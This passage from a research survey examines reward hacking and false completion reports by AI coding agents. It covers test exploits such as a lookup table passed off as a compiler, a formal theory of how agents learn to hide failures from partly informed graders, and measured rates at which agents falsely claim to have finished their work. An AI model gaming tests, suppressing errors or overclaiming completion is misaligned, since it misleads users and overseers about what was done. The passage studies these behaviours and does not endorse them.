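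Correcting the reward reduced the hacking but did not remove the knowledge behind it. When the researchers switched to the complete tests at step 180, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model still answered the three questions as well as before. When they brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one.

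Hacking also rose with model size, from 8% of attempts at the end of training for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 48% for one with 7 billion. These results all come from programming tasks with known loopholes, and agents in less artificial settings may learn differently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a group of OpenAI agents under evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation was scored.

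### Visible tests and held-out tests

Researchers can detect some of this by keeping back tests that the agent never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests check each feature by itself. The held-out tests combine the same features and add no new requirements, so a program that meets the written specification should pass both. The measure of reward hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

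$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, regardless of the model. The gap at the 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. But size was a poor predictor of the gap in any single run ($R^2 = 0.21$).

In the clearest exploit, the agent wrote a lookup table instead of a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results, and wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the right one. This code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program kept the lookup table because it selected code by its score on the visible tests.

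Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this isn't deliberate hacking, so $\Delta$ measures how far the visible score overstates the result, whatever the cause. Adding visible tests that combine features did not reliably help, since it cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

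*EvilGenie* (2025) holds back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and treats a solution that passes all the visible tests but fails a held-out one as a possible hack. It then relies on human review, because a legitimate solution can fail an unusual case. A solution that combines a partial hack with a real algorithm can also pass many held-out tests. In *EvilGenie*, language-model judges detected hacks much better than held-out tests did.

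Hacking can be tempting simply because it saves work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found attempted exploits on 15 of 20 audited tasks. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. None of them earned any reward, so careful test design can prevent exploits from succeeding even if agents still attempt them.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software. When a component was missing, some agents made up a replacement that let the setup pass its checks. Telling them not to do this made it less common but did not prevent it, so an unclear objective can't fully explain the behavior.

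### A grader who sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when people grade an agent but see only part of what it did. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare attempts, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward.

Let $G(h)$ be the true value of an episode $h$, and let $o(h)$ be what the grader sees of it, such as a log file. The grader forms a belief $B$ about which episode could have produced that log, and rates the episode by its expected value:

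$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B\big(h' \mid o(h)\big)\, G(h')$$

Training then favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, called $J_{\text{obs}}$, not the one with the highest average true value $J$. The grader can be wrong about an episode in two directions:

$$E^+(h) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(h) - G(h)\big), \qquad E^-(h) = \max\big(0,\ G(h) - G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big)$$

The first is an overestimate and the second an underestimate. Lang and colleagues use their averages to define two failures, each in comparison with a truly best policy:

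- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better than the best policy, and the grader overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the agent really does worse than the best policy, and the grader underestimates it less. It has given up some true value to make a good impression.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training picks a policy that only looks best over one that is best. For any policy, the apparent score minus the true score equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The chosen policy has a higher apparent score and a lower true score than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the chosen policy. The grader must therefore overestimate the chosen policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less.

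Suppose a success scores 1, a failure that the grader sees scores 0, and a failure that the agent hides scores 0.8 because the grader assumes the agent probably succeeded. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and shows its failures averages 0.6. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time and hides its failures averages $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. Training therefore favors the worse agent, whose average score overestimates its success rate by 0.4, an effect called deceptive inflation.

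Hiding failures also weakens the incentive to improve. Raising the success rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.10 to the score of an agent that shows its failures, but only 0.02 to the score of one that hides them. An agent that hid its failures and never succeeded would still score 0.8. The open agent would score higher in the original comparison only if the grader gave hidden failures less than 0.2.

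On a task too hard for the agent, GRPO would quickly reinforce hiding failures. If all eight attempts in a group fail and two of them hide it, those two get a reward of 0.8 and the rest get 0. Each hidden failure then has an advantage of 1.73, and each open one has −0.58. With an accurate grader, all eight rewards would be 0 and the group would provide no training signal.

### Trust and suspicion

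A more suspicious grader can prevent some hiding, but suspicion also has a drawback. In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent must install a graphics driver and then a second package, and the grader reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may never have tried to install it, or may have hidden a failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the grader assigns to a hidden failure.

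A visible failure costs 5 points, and a hidden one costs $5 + r$, where $r$ is the grader's extra penalty for hiding. A silent log therefore costs the agent $p(5+r)$ on average in the grader's eyes. Hiding errors pays if this is less than the cost of a visible failure:

$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If $r$ is 5, the agent learns to hide errors when the grader's suspicion is below 50%. If $r$ is 20, the threshold falls to 20%.

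Suppose the second package is so likely to fail that the agent does best to stop after installing the driver. Stopping also leaves nothing in the log about the second package. A grader whose suspicion is above the limit will penalize this honest choice, so the agent learns to attempt the installation just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification.

An agent can gain by hiding failures only while the grader misjudges it. If the grader knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, it would know how often silence means failure, and its scores would match the true ones on average. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so the grader's beliefs can go out of date.

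Lang and colleagues also tried building the grader's limited view into training. In three of four small simulated cases, this produced the best policy where ordinary training had not. But the method requires information about what the grader believes, and even that may not be enough. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, no number of comparisons can reveal how the grader values each case separately.

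The theory assumes that the agent sees the full state, but a language-model agent often doesn't. It may not know that it has failed, and a grader with a partial view could then discourage it from finding out. In the earlier example, the agent restarted a service and read "OK". A second check might put an error in the log where the grader will see it. If the grader accepts the first "OK", skipping the check avoids that risk, so training could teach the agent to gather less information.

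### False reports of completion

Users of coding agents are often partly informed graders, because they read the final message but not the hundreds of actions before it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' final messages with their actions. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had done the review. Every collection fit in the model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent had read at least one line that appeared in no other file.

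By this lenient standard, 67.9% of the reviews were incomplete. In 80.4% of the incomplete ones, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. These are the results for six of the models, out of 100 reviews each:

| Model | Incomplete | Claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
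| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased coverage, but most of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

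These agents had evidence in their own transcripts that the work was unfinished, unlike an agent that wrongly believes a hidden sub-goal is complete. This doesn't prove that they intended to deceive, and Smyth and colleagues don't claim that they did. An agent can lose track of which files it has opened, just as the agents in Park and colleagues' grids lost track of the cells they had visited. The experiment shows that a grader who trusted the final message would often reward unfinished work, but it can't show whether training against partly informed graders produced the habit.

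Many false reports present an intermediate result as the final one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it examined, or 69.3%, overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to a place the request wasn't tracking, so the user's request was still open. The tests measured the code correctly but didn't check whether it had been uploaded to the right place.

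False reports seem to be rarer when someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also covers τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation used to test AREW. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telephone support, where the simulated customer can see whether the phone works. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in other ways, and only one of the three has a customer who can check the result.

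A language model that reads the transcript is a poor substitute for such a customer. The judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* had to tell false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 in the customer-service tasks, even with the full task specification. They rated transcripts with confident phrases such as "successfully" much higher, whether or not the task was complete. A simple program that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Judges may do better in *EvilGenie* because a hack is visible in the code, whereas a missing refund leaves little trace in a conversation. An agent trained against the customer-service judges could raise its reward by sounding more certain.

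### Does exploration increase or reduce reward hacking?

An exploration bonus makes rare behaviour more common, and both good solutions and exploits can be rare. Suppose an incorrect program that passes the tests turns up once in 10,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts has a 0.08% chance of containing one. If a novelty bonus makes such programs a hundred times as common, that chance rises to 7.7%. If the other seven attempts fail, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 2.65, and further training makes it more common still. The same calculation applies to an equally rare correct program.

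Giving the bonus only to successful attempts, as ExTra does, would not help here, because the program that awards the bonus relies on the same tests. It would count the exploit as an unusual correct answer and reward it twice. Some information-gain rewards carry a related risk. If the agent is rewarded for learning the rules of its environment in general, it may also be rewarded for learning how the scorer works. A reward for locating the knife avoids this problem because it covers only one fact.

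Whether exploration helps therefore depends on which behaviour the measure pays most for and which one the agent finds first:

| Situation | Likely effect of more exploration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent settles on a shortcut, but the intended behaviour earns more | less hacking | walking into the water in Island Navigation |
| The exploit earns the most and is easy to find | little change | the shortcut in Absent Supervisor |
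| The exploit earns the most and is hard to find | more hacking | Motif's hallucinated Oracle |

*SAGE* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries so that they find better documents, but the model fell into the habit of copying the query unchanged. *SAGE* added a penalty for exact copies and a prompt that encouraged new wording, and its tests supported both measures. But the penalty applies only to this one known shortcut, so the result is weak evidence for exploration bonuses in general.

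Motif is the clearest case of an intrinsic reward increasing exploitation, since agents with only the task reward never reached the false Oracle. Searching through more candidate solutions can also increase exploitation, without any training. When Zhao and colleagues let coding agents search for longer, the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests did not close, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. One such search produced the lookup-table compiler.

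Çağatan and Zhao's entropy bonus comes closest to a direct test in language-model agents, and it changed neither exploit. But the bonus only encourages variety in individual words, and both exploits were easy to find without it. A better test would train the same agent with and without a novelty or information-gain reward, in an environment where the exploit is hard to find, and count how often each version uses the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides suitable text games, with built-in exploits that a program can detect.
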